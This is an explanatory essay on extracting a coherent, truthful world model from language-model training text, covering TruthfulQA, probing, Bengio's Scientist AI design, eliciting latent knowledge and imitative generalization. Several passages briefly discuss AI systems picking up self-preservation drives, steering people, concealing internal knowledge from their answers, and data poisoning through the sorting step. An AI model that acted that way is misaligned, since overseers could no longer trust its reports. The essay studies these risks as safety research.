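# Extracting a coherent world model from a language model's training text

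## What it means to recover a world model from text, and why imitation is different

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, including web pages, books, news, forum posts and computer code. In pre-training, the first phase, the network learns to predict how each piece of text continues. The people who wrote the text knew a great deal about the world, but they also made mistakes, told lies, wrote novels and passed on what they had heard.

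Several research proposals treat a language model's training text as evidence, much as a historian treats letters and chronicles, and try to recover from it one consistent set of beliefs about the world. ("Belief" here means the probability that a system assigns to a statement, and implies nothing about inner experience.) Pre-training, by contrast, teaches a model to imitate text by predicting what someone would write, which differs from what is true wherever many people write things that are false.

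### What next-token prediction rewards

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context $x$ and the tokens so far, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token that the writer actually put in position $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the average of this loss over the training text equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution lies from that of the text, and it is zero only when the two coincide. The constant does not depend on the model. So the lowest possible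 loss belongs to the model whose probabilities match the frequencies of the text, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as $\hat{p} = p$. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

In an invented example, a hundred documents contain the words "In daily life a person uses". Eighty continue with "ten percent of the brain", which is a myth, and twenty with "all of the brain". If the model gives the myth probability $q$, its average loss is $-0.8 \log q - 0.2 \log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.8/q = 0.2/(1-q)$, hence $q = 0.8$, with a loss of about 0.50 in natural logarithms. A model that gave the myth probability 0.01, as a neurologist might, would have a loss of about 3.69, more than seven times as high, and training would push it towards 0.8. The calculation depends only on how often each continuation appears, so the answer would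 still be 0.8 if the myth were true.

Real models condition on much more than one sentence. Suppose that seventy of the documents are forum posts, all of which repeat the myth, and thirty are textbooks, ten of which repeat it. The best prediction gives the myth a probability of 1.0 after the signs of a forum post and one third after the signs of a textbook. Imitation therefore rewards a network for working out who is writing and what such people tend to say. Since careful writers keep close to the facts, it may even reward the network for representing the facts. Truth would then be a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what people wrote. This possibility gives the research programme its hope, although the network's output is still a forecast of text.

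The same distinction applies to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if a share $p$ of the statements it gives probability $p$ turn out true. Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training tends to produce a kind of calibration: if scaling all the probabilities above some threshold up or down would lower the loss, training is not yet complete. They point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But pre-training fits the probabilities to the text, so they fit the world only as far as the text does. In the example, 0.8 is a perfect forecast of what people write but a bad estimate of how the brain works.

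Removing falsehoods from the training text would not stop a model from producing them. Kalai and colleagues prove that even when every training sentence is true, a well-calibrated base model (one that has only been pre-trained) will make errors about arbitrary facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to invent at least about 20 percent of birthdays. Spreading probability over many dates is reasonable when the date is unknown, but a falsehood arises when the system draws one of those dates and states it as fact.

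### Imitated falsehoods, in 2021 and since

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The paper calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on the training distribution. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant with internet access.

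TruthfulQA found that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied with a remark about glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The loss function makes this result expected, since a larger model fits the text better, including its superstitions.

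Lin and colleagues dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more using what they had learned. This selection could have biased the results, but the GPT-Neo/J models, which they didn't use for filtering, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the misconceptions caused more of the trouble than the form of the questions did.

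That trend, reported in 2021, has not lasted. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's makers, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that truthfulness seems to improve with size even among base models. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so the later stages of training supply much of the improvement. The benchmark's two-choice version can also be partly solved without the questions. *Judging by the cover*, a 2026 analysis, reports that six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, are enough to pick out the true answer 68.9 percent of the time.

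Other tests point the same way. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four chat models about fifty popular myths. The models endorsed between 8 and 24 percent of them, while the human results used for comparison were 51 and 63 percent. Koopman and Zuccon then had a language model write a short passage in favour of each myth and added it to the question. Endorsement rose to 65 percent for Llama 3 and 51 percent for Gemini, but fell from 8 to 4 percent for Llama 4. With passages against the myths, it fell to zero for every model but one. Most of these models would argue and accept either side, which makes it hard to tell what they believe.

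In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the open model OLMo3 saved at different points in pre-training. They showed each copy obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, and then tested it on claims where truth and plausibility diverge, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance jumped back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, even while scores on standard benchmarks stayed level, and it did not steadily improve with more pre-training. Larger models were steadier, but their performance also jumped on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of computing an answer compete for the network's capacity. If so, a low loss is poor evidence that the model relies on the general one.

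### World models, probes and coherence

Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it. For recovering beliefs from text, a world model is a representation of a domain's states and of how they depend on and follow from one another. It can be used to answer many different questions.

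World models differ in how many questions they can answer, and what kinds. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. At the bottom is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery has moving parts, so it also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell saw some evidence of maps and orreries in language models, but not much evidence of simulators.

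Researchers look for a world model inside a network by studying its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the network processes text. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a review is favourable. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, so if it succeeds on new inputs, the activations must already encode the property in a form that is simple to extract. A more powerful probe may compute the property itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the network represents.

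Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this practice into a definition. Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the process by which it gives rise to data $X$, such as people writing documents. Cut the network in two at some layer, so that $f_1$ maps the data to activations $Z$ and $f_2$ maps $Z$ to the output. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $\varphi: W \to M$ and $g: Z \to M$ such that

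$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

We get the same $M$ whether we simplify the world directly or run the text it produced through the first part of the network and then apply the probe $g$.

The definition alone would let in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could compute $M$ directly from the input, and "emergent" if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if $M$ predicts some aspect of the network's later output. Their example is a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

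This definition is useful and deliberately weak, since it requires a representation of states but not of how actions change them. In the example, $M$ is a writer's mood. A network could also satisfy the definition by representing what forum users and neurologists each say about the brain, without representing anything about the brain itself. Li and colleagues speculate that the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, which operates only in some contexts. Local models might contradict one another.

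Coherence rules that out. It is the agreement of a set of beliefs with logic and the laws of probability, of which four do most of the work:

- $0 \le P(A) \le 1$, and a logical truth has probability 1.
- $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$.
- If $A$ entails $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$.
- $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$.

A perfect imitator can break the laws of probability. Suppose 80 percent of the documents that ask whether people use at most ten percent of their brains answer "true", and 60 percent of the documents that ask whether people use more than ten percent also answer "true", because different people write them. The imitator then assigns 0.8 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. These probabilities sum to 1.4 instead of 1, but changing either one would not reduce the loss, because each matches the frequency of "true" answers to its own question.

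Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth. Someone who is certain of the myth and of everything that follows from it satisfies all four laws.

### Surface statistics or a model of the world

Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, takes its title from the best-known dispute in this area. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that language models learn world models. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that predicts text accurately must learn a compressed, usable representation of that world.

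Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is far less predictable. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his example that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while there is still no fully self-driving car. A month later he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

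The two are partly addressing different questions. A system could fail to learn driving from text and still hold a good model of chemistry or of the French Revolution. For extracting a coherent world model, the more troublesome objection is that the knowledge is there but in pieces. After reviewing experiments with board games, Mitchell concluded in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that large "bags of heuristics", many narrow rules of thumb, might explain much of what looked like a world model. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* grants that language models contain many implicit models but denies that they form a single coherent one. Its author told a reader that "it's a bunch of fragments". Even a friendly account, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), suggests that next-token prediction on diverse data may learn a mixture of predictive models.

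There is no longer serious doubt that such systems are capable. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians verified it the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post on the news "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". "Stochastic parrot" is a sceptic's term for a language model.

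Today's leading systems are also no longer trained only to imitate text. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Half of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning, according to *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025). The argument about the optimum of the loss therefore applies strictly to base models.

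Systems trained on text prediction and then reinforcement learning can solve research-level mathematics, but it is still an open question whether their beliefs form one consistent set that someone can extract. Success in mathematics does not settle this, because a proof checker can reject a bad step, while most claims about history, medicine or politics have no such checker. Polling many models is a weak substitute. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that it usually does not make answers more truthful, because the models often make the same mistakes.

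### Three routes

One route is to change the data and train a new model. In contextualization, for example, developers rewrite each record as either a verified fact or a report that a named source said something, so that a model can learn to predict facts separately from what people say. This route requires a supply of verified facts. It also requires identifiability, which means that enough data of this kind would single out one answer. If a world where a myth is true would produce the same records as a world where people merely repeat it, a model can't learn from those records which world is real, however long it trains.

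Researchers can also read beliefs from an existing model, either by probing its activations or by looking at the probabilities it gives to statements, which takes far fewer resources. This works only if imitation or later training has left a representation of truth in the network, and a probe can distinguish it from a representation of what most people say. Popular opinion is correct on many topics, so a probe that detects it would look like a probe for truth until someone tested it on a common misconception.

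The remaining route is to write the beliefs down as an explicit body of statements with probabilities attached, which people can read, check and correct. Ordinary software has long used explicit models. Marcus points out in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that a video game may keep a record of its map, where each character stands and what the main character carries. This is easier for a game than for the real world, because the game's programmers decide what its world contains. Scale is also an obstacle, because a million statements form about 500 billion pairs, and some contradictions appear only among three or more statements.

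## A predictor of truth trained on records of who said what

The most detailed plan for changing the training data is Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he launched in June 2025. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts estimating this probability with imitating text.

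Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives it a mathematical form. Safety is their main concern. They worry that a network trained to imitate people will pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for answers people like will teach it to steer people. But the design would also produce a single set of probabilities about the world from text whose writers disagree.

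### Facts and communication acts

The first step is contextualization, in which an automatic process turns every source into records of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something, with the place and date, and leaves open whether the claim is true. Communication acts are the default, so most ordinary text is recorded that way. Bengio called this step a "truthification pipeline" in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

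Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. A language model trained on that page learns to write similar text. The contextualized version is the true statement that the society's page made this claim in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the data. By contrast, "The Earth orbits the Sun" is recorded as a fact.

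Contextualization removes the contradictions from the training data by recording each claim as something a particular person wrote. The records of what a flat-earther and an astronomer wrote can both be accurate even though their claims conflict. An imitator would reproduce the disagreement, whereas contextualization turns both documents into evidence about one variable, the shape of the Earth.

The same step deals with sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" has no truth value, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true, but they can agree that a particular person said it. However, the design's accuracy guarantees cover only claims with a definite truth value, so a user can't rely on it to find the right answer in ethics.

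Choosing what counts as a fact is harder than the flat-Earth example suggests. Even "the Earth orbits the Sun" is an inference from many observations rather than an instrument reading. Bengio and colleagues want scientific theories that arrive through papers and books to count as communication acts by default, so that the Predictor need not accept the current consensus, but they also let the designers give some scientific statements factual status. Such a statement has probability 1, and no later evidence can lower it. If the designers give a mistaken result this status, the system will adjust everything else to fit it. The designers must therefore make some judgements about truth before they have a Predictor to help them, though treating theories as communication acts by default reduces the number.

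### Statements, causes and the posterior

Each valid statement $s$ has a Boolean variable $v_s$, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The dataset $D_n = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is a list of $n$ statements observed to be true, mostly of the form "source A wrote B on this date". Other variables represent which statements made it into the data, because people don't write things down at random. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so a reader who didn't account for this would overestimate the danger of flying.

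A causal model $W$ describes how the variables depend on one another. It gives every variable $v$ an equation

$$v = f_v(\mathrm{pa}_v, \eta_v),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_v$ are the variables that directly influence $v$ and $\eta_v$ is random noise. Whether a web page contains a certain claim might depend on what its writers believe and whom they want to persuade, and what they believe might depend on the facts. Nobody could list an equation for every possible statement, so $W$ is a computer program that produces the equation for any variable on request. The design requires future events to follow the same equations as similar events in the past, which is how records of the past can support a forecast.

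The prior $P_0$ is a starting belief about which causal model is correct. It gives every program some probability and strongly favours short ones. In the usual version of such a prior, each extra bit of length halves the probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its probability. This counts against a flat-Earth theory, because its program would have to explain separately why astronomers, pilots and surveyors all write as though the Earth were round.

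The target is the prior updated on the whole dataset:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $y$ is the statement being asked about, and $x$ is any information that comes with the question. In effect, $P_n$ averages the answers of all the causal models, giving more weight to models that are short and fit the records well. The formula has no term for how a text would continue or what the questioner hopes to hear. Since $P_n$ is a single probability distribution, it is coherent by construction.

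Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates $P_n$ and its answers are not influenced by a wish to bring about some outcome. Such a predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) disputes their view that honesty secures safety, partly because the norms of honesty depend on a speaker's social role and the role of AI systems is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues' narrow sense of honesty is enough for recovering a world model.

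No computer could work out $P_n$ exactly, because that would mean weighing every possible program. The Predictor, written $Q$, is a neural network trained to approximate it. Its training objective $J$ must satisfy

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n.$$

The central difference from imitation is that the posterior now has the lowest loss, rather than the frequencies of the text. But the condition describes what an objective must achieve and doesn't provide one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that training should work by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities. Consistency isn't enough, since coherent beliefs can still be false. A working $J$ would also have to constrain $Q$ using the records and the prior, without anyone knowing the right answers in advance.

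The accuracy results apply given enough data and computing power, and one of them concerns overconfidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures shrinks to zero as training goes on. But their proof assumes that $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on the questions users will ask, which leaves very little to prove.

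The safety case adds a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues expect both quantities to be small, although nobody can compute them directly.

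### The Explainer

Almost all the records show only that somebody said something, so the Predictor needs a way to learn about the content of those statements. A second trained component, the Explainer, provides this by proposing a few latent statements for any question that might help explain the answer. The Predictor then assigns all the probabilities. LawZero describes the pair as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator".

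Take an invented case. Let $z$ be the statement that an artist finished a certain painting in 1650, and let $y$ be the statement that a museum's catalogue gives that date. The Predictor thinks the date is probably right, $Q(z) = 0.8$. If it is right, the catalogue very likely gives it, $Q(y \mid z) = 0.9$. If it is wrong, the catalogue might give it anyway, $Q(y \mid \text{not } z) = 0.2$. The probability of finding the date in the catalogue is then

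$$Q(y) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

With dozens of latent statements, there are too many combinations to add up, so the system uses Monte Carlo averaging. It draws samples, making $z$ true in about 80 percent of them, and averages the answers. Bengio and colleagues compare this to slow, deliberate thought. The Predictor can also answer in a single pass through the network, which they compare to intuition. In their example, a network's initial estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be very uncertain, but judging the steps of a proposed proof can make the estimate more confident.

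The fast answer and the slow one should agree. Otherwise, the predictor's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. If the network's immediate estimate of $y$ were 0.6, at least one of its four numbers would have to be wrong, and training is supposed to penalise the mismatch. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current frontier models, which have had no such training, already give answers that agree in this way when they must infer the latent variable from evidence.

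Whenever a question involves a record that someone asserted $x$, the Explainer must include "$x$ is true" among its latent statements. Without this rule, the Predictor could merely imitate what people say, learning in great detail who asserts what but never estimating whether the assertions are true.

Suppose the catalogue gives the painting's date as 1650. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the date is correct rises from 0.8 to $0.72 / 0.76$, or about 0.95, so a record of what the catalogue says gives the Predictor evidence about the painting itself. If the catalogue were equally likely to print 1650 whether or not the date was right, the probability would stay at 0.8. The Predictor therefore has to estimate how reliable each source is, a problem with a long literature, and the records include names and dates to help with this.

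The system can still predict text. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization adds information to the data without removing any, so one could recover a language model's next-token probabilities by asking the right questions. For a document that begins "In daily life a person uses", one would ask for the probability that the author's next word was "ten", and ask separately how much of the brain people use.

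### Whether facts make the best explanations

Requiring the Explainer to mention the truth of a claim does not ensure that its explanations depend on that truth. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption they call factual latent dominance. With enough data, they expect the causal models with the most posterior weight to give a central role to facts about the world as well as to what people say.

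Their argument is that the world generally causes beliefs, and beliefs cause statements, so facts lie upstream of text. One fact can also account for statements by many people in many places. To put invented numbers on this, suppose ten chemists report that a compound dissolves in water. A model that treats each report as a separate coin toss gives the ten reports a probability of $0.5^{10}$, about 0.001. Another model has a single latent fact, true with probability 0.5, which each chemist reports correctly 90 percent of the time. It gives the same reports a probability of

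$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.17,$$

about 180 times as high. With a prior that halves the weight for every extra bit, the second model could be seven bits longer and still come out ahead. More reports would increase its lead.

The latent variable could be renamed "chemists generally believe that the compound dissolves" without changing any of the numbers. The calculation therefore shows that the reports have a common cause, but not that the cause is a fact about the compound. Popular myths have common causes too, such as a textbook that everyone read at school. This makes the argument strong against a model in which statements have no deeper explanation, but much weaker against one in which they stem from shared beliefs. If the data contain only reports, the model with beliefs alone may even be shorter, because it has one fewer link.

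A fact is worth including if it explains something that beliefs leave unexplained. Whether the compound dissolves could explain many such things, including laboratory readings and the success or failure of recipes that depend on its dissolving. The design includes such measurements in the data as factual observations, along with replicated experiments and proofs. Coverage will be uneven, though. Chemistry has millions of measurements, while the only evidence of who ordered a medieval murder may be testimony, most of it from people with an interest in the answer.

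The design could still work for history if it learned from better-documented subjects how people's beliefs usually depend on the facts. A short program can reuse one mechanism in many places, and a general rule such as "eyewitnesses without a motive to lie are mostly right" takes few bits to encode. But a rule learned from, say, chemists, who have little reason to mislead anyone about solubility, might transfer badly to court chroniclers, who often had strong reasons to mislead.

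No design can recover truths that aren't identifiable from the data. If every surviving source repeats a falsehood and no measurement contradicts it, even the exact posterior may give the falsehood a high probability.

Bengio and colleagues describe the dominance of factual latents as an unproven assumption that needs testing. They suggest that researchers could examine what the Explainer proposes in a working system and check whether the Predictor's answers about a claim are consistent with its answers about who asserts that claim.

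### Truth, or what people believe

Even if facts explain the data best, the words still have to refer to those facts. When a user asks for the probability that "the compound dissolves in water", the network must treat this as a question about the compound. It might instead have learned to treat the plain sentence as meaning that informed people think the compound dissolves. The two readings give different answers only where informed people are wrong.

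This is one form of a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021 and called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A network may represent something internally that its answers do not reveal. If people train it on questions whose answers they know, it can succeed either by reporting what it represents or by predicting what people would conclude. The training data may not distinguish these strategies, but the trainers want the network to report what it represents even on questions they cannot answer themselves.

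Bengio and colleagues reply to the question about meaning with an argument they call semantic anchoring. The same string of words names both the latent fact and the content of what people assert, so the network can compress its data by using one representation for both. That representation then has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and statements that follow from the claim or contradict it. A variable with an unintended meaning might fit some of this evidence, but it would conflict with the rest or need a longer description.

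This rules out the crudest deviant reading, in which "$x$" means "someone believes $x$". Under that reading, both $x$ and its negation would often be true, and the Predictor would break the laws of probability. "Informed opinion holds that $x$" is harder to rule out, because it survives translation and paraphrase, and experts mostly accept what follows from their views. Records of measurements that went against expert opinion distinguish this reading from truth. Science has produced many of these, for instance when large trials overturned standard treatments. Only an experiment can settle whether a network would learn the difference from such cases and then apply it to subjects where they are rare.

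The proposed answer to ELK depends on the Explainer. The system has to do its latent reasoning in explicit sentences, and the Predictor gives each sentence a probability that feeds into the final answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion would make those probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalise it. Users can also ask about any latent statement in factual form, rather than as a communication act, which would tell them only what a person would say.

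They concede that this does not fully solve the problem. The network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, and it could have inferred things that never appear in its answers. They argue that their safety guarantees hold without a complete solution. Bengio similarly claimed in his talk that such a system may withhold information but will not lie.

The reply works better against hidden reasoning than against a shifted meaning. If the network interpreted every plain sentence as a statement about informed opinion, its explanations would look the same. An auditor who read "the compound dissolves in water, 0.95" could not tell from this which reading produced the number. For weakly anchored statements, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to allow for both readings and answer with suitable uncertainty. That helps only if training has preserved the reading people intended.

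They do propose tests that could expose the fault. Researchers could compare answers to "$x$" and "source A said $x$", rephrase or translate the question, or check that the probabilities respect contradiction and entailment. Their most telling suggestion is to ask factual questions in subjects where the training data consisted mostly of communication acts. Common misconceptions would suit this test. Researchers could leave the measurements that refute a myth out of the training data, keep the evidence from which a careful reader could still work out the truth, and see whether the Predictor favors the answer the evidence supports or the myth.

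### Learning causes by reading

Another objection is that nobody can learn what causes what without acting. Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which the design builds on, distinguishes observing that two things go together from doing something and watching the result. A system that only reads would seem to be limited to observing that things go together.

Suppose two dials, A and B, each read high on half of all days, and when one is high, so is the other 90 percent of the time. Either A drives B or B drives A, and both models fit the records equally well. If the models are equally long, the posterior gives each a probability of 0.5. If someone forces A to read high, the probability that B reads high is 0.9 under the first model and 0.5 under the second. Averaging over the posterior gives 0.7, and more days of observation would not change that.

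Bengio and colleagues' design contains most of a reply to this objection, although they do not put it in these terms. Text contains many reports of what happened when people acted. Suppose the data include ten reliable reports in which someone forced dial A high, and B then read high nine times. These results have probability $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$ under the first model and $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ under the second, a ratio of about 40 to 1. The posterior for "A drives B" rises to about 0.98, and the answer to the question rises from 0.7 to 0.89. Someone who reads about ten trials can learn as much from them as the person who ran them, if the reports are trustworthy. Dates also help, because the design does not allow a later event to cause an earlier one.

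The Predictor must also learn to answer questions about interventions, which the paper writes with Pearl's notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. Its own published answers count as interventions. For example, a price forecast can move the market, so the system has to predict the effect of releasing the forecast and look for a number that will still be right once traders have seen it. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately constructed cases of this kind to the training data.

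If nobody has done an experiment, the Predictor cannot learn its result from text. Its posterior should then stay spread over the rival models, which is correct given the available evidence but not very useful. If users want a more definite answer, people or separate, auditable software can run the experiment and add the result to the data for a later round of training. Training the Predictor through trial and error would undermine the safety argument, because it would reward the Predictor for its effects on the world.

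This reply answers the objection in principle. How well it works in practice depends on another of the paper's requirements, that a growing dataset eventually reveals everything about the causal structure that observable events could reveal. Medicine may come close on some questions because it has controlled trials. The causes of wars and recessions are much harder to establish because researchers can almost never run experiments on them.

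### What LawZero has built, and its funding

Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. Those two changes are most of the work, and neither is finished. Bengio and colleagues state what the objective and contextualization must achieve, but give no formula for the objective and no algorithm for contextualization. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's July 2 announcement of the paper, presents the paper as a new mathematical framework.

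Contextualization may be the harder of the two to get right. The process has to find the speaker, date and claim in billions of documents full of quotations, irony and unsigned text, and no team of people could check the results by hand. A language model could do the sorting, but its own misconceptions might influence which statements it marks as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend checks on data quality, but if the process wrongly marked even one statement in a million as a fact, a billion statements would yield a thousand false certainties. An attacker who wrote false web pages would influence the predictor less than they would an ordinary language model, since the pages would count only as evidence that someone wrote them. But an attacker who could fool the sorting process into marking false statements as facts would influence it more.

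The plan is also expensive, because the Predictor has to learn language and everything else from contextualized data instead of starting from an existing language model. As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published an experiment that trained a predictor this way. Bengio and colleagues list testing contextualization and the assumptions about meaning as future work.

LawZero now has far more money for such work. It had raised US$30 million by its launch and more than US$35 million by the time of a later Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026 the Canadian and German governments named its research as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On July 27 LawZero (2026) announced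 that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

The largest sum came on September 16, when LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. That figure is a maximum, although some press coverage reported the full amount as secured. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) adds that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

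Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast in April 2026, notes that critics question how technically solid the approach would be in practice. They also fear that it will arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems improve so fast and cost so much to match. A cheaper experiment could address the technical doubts sooner. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. The resulting model would keep what it had learned from imitation, so it would not be the Predictor they describe, but the experiment could show whether the method makes a model's answers more accurate.

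## Other proposals for getting an explicit model of the world out of text

Scientist AI would keep its beliefs in the weights of a neural network, where people could reach them only by asking questions. Several other proposals would write the model of the world down as ordinary prose, program code or a collection of scientific laws. Another would leave the beliefs inside a language model but label its training text, so that users know what they are asking about.

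### A description that people can judge

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who described the ELK problem, proposed a method called imitative generalization, or "learning the prior". Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version. It starts from data $D$, a set of questions $x$ with known answers $y$. A computer searches for a text $z$ that people find plausible and that helps them predict the answers:

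$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \Big].$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is the probability people give the text before they look at the data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they give an answer if they assume the text is true. This is Bayesian updating with human judgements as both the prior and the likelihood. People then use $z^*$ to answer new questions.

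In Barnes's example, $D$ contains labelled photographs of dogs, and every husky in it happens to stand on snow. One candidate for $z$ describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another describes it as any dog above a patch of white. With invented numbers, suppose there are twenty photographs, and people using either text give the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. The data then add $20 \ln 0.9 \approx -2.1$ to both scores. If people give the first text a prior of 0.01 and the second 0.00001, the totals are about $-6.7$ and $-13.6$. The search therefore picks the first text, and a person who reads it can recognise a husky on grass.

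The data's contribution grows with the number of photographs, while the prior's advantage stays at 6.9. If the snow text fitted a little better, at 0.95 per photograph, it would take the lead at 128 photographs. Human good sense therefore protects against absurd explanations only when they fit the data about as well as sensible ones.

For a language model's training text, $x$ could be the start of a document and $y$ its continuation. A good $z$ would have to describe the writers as well as the world, because "people use all of the brain" predicts forum posts badly unless $z$ also mentions the myth. The readers' misconceptions would enter through the prior, because people who believe a myth might well prefer a $z$ that repeats it.

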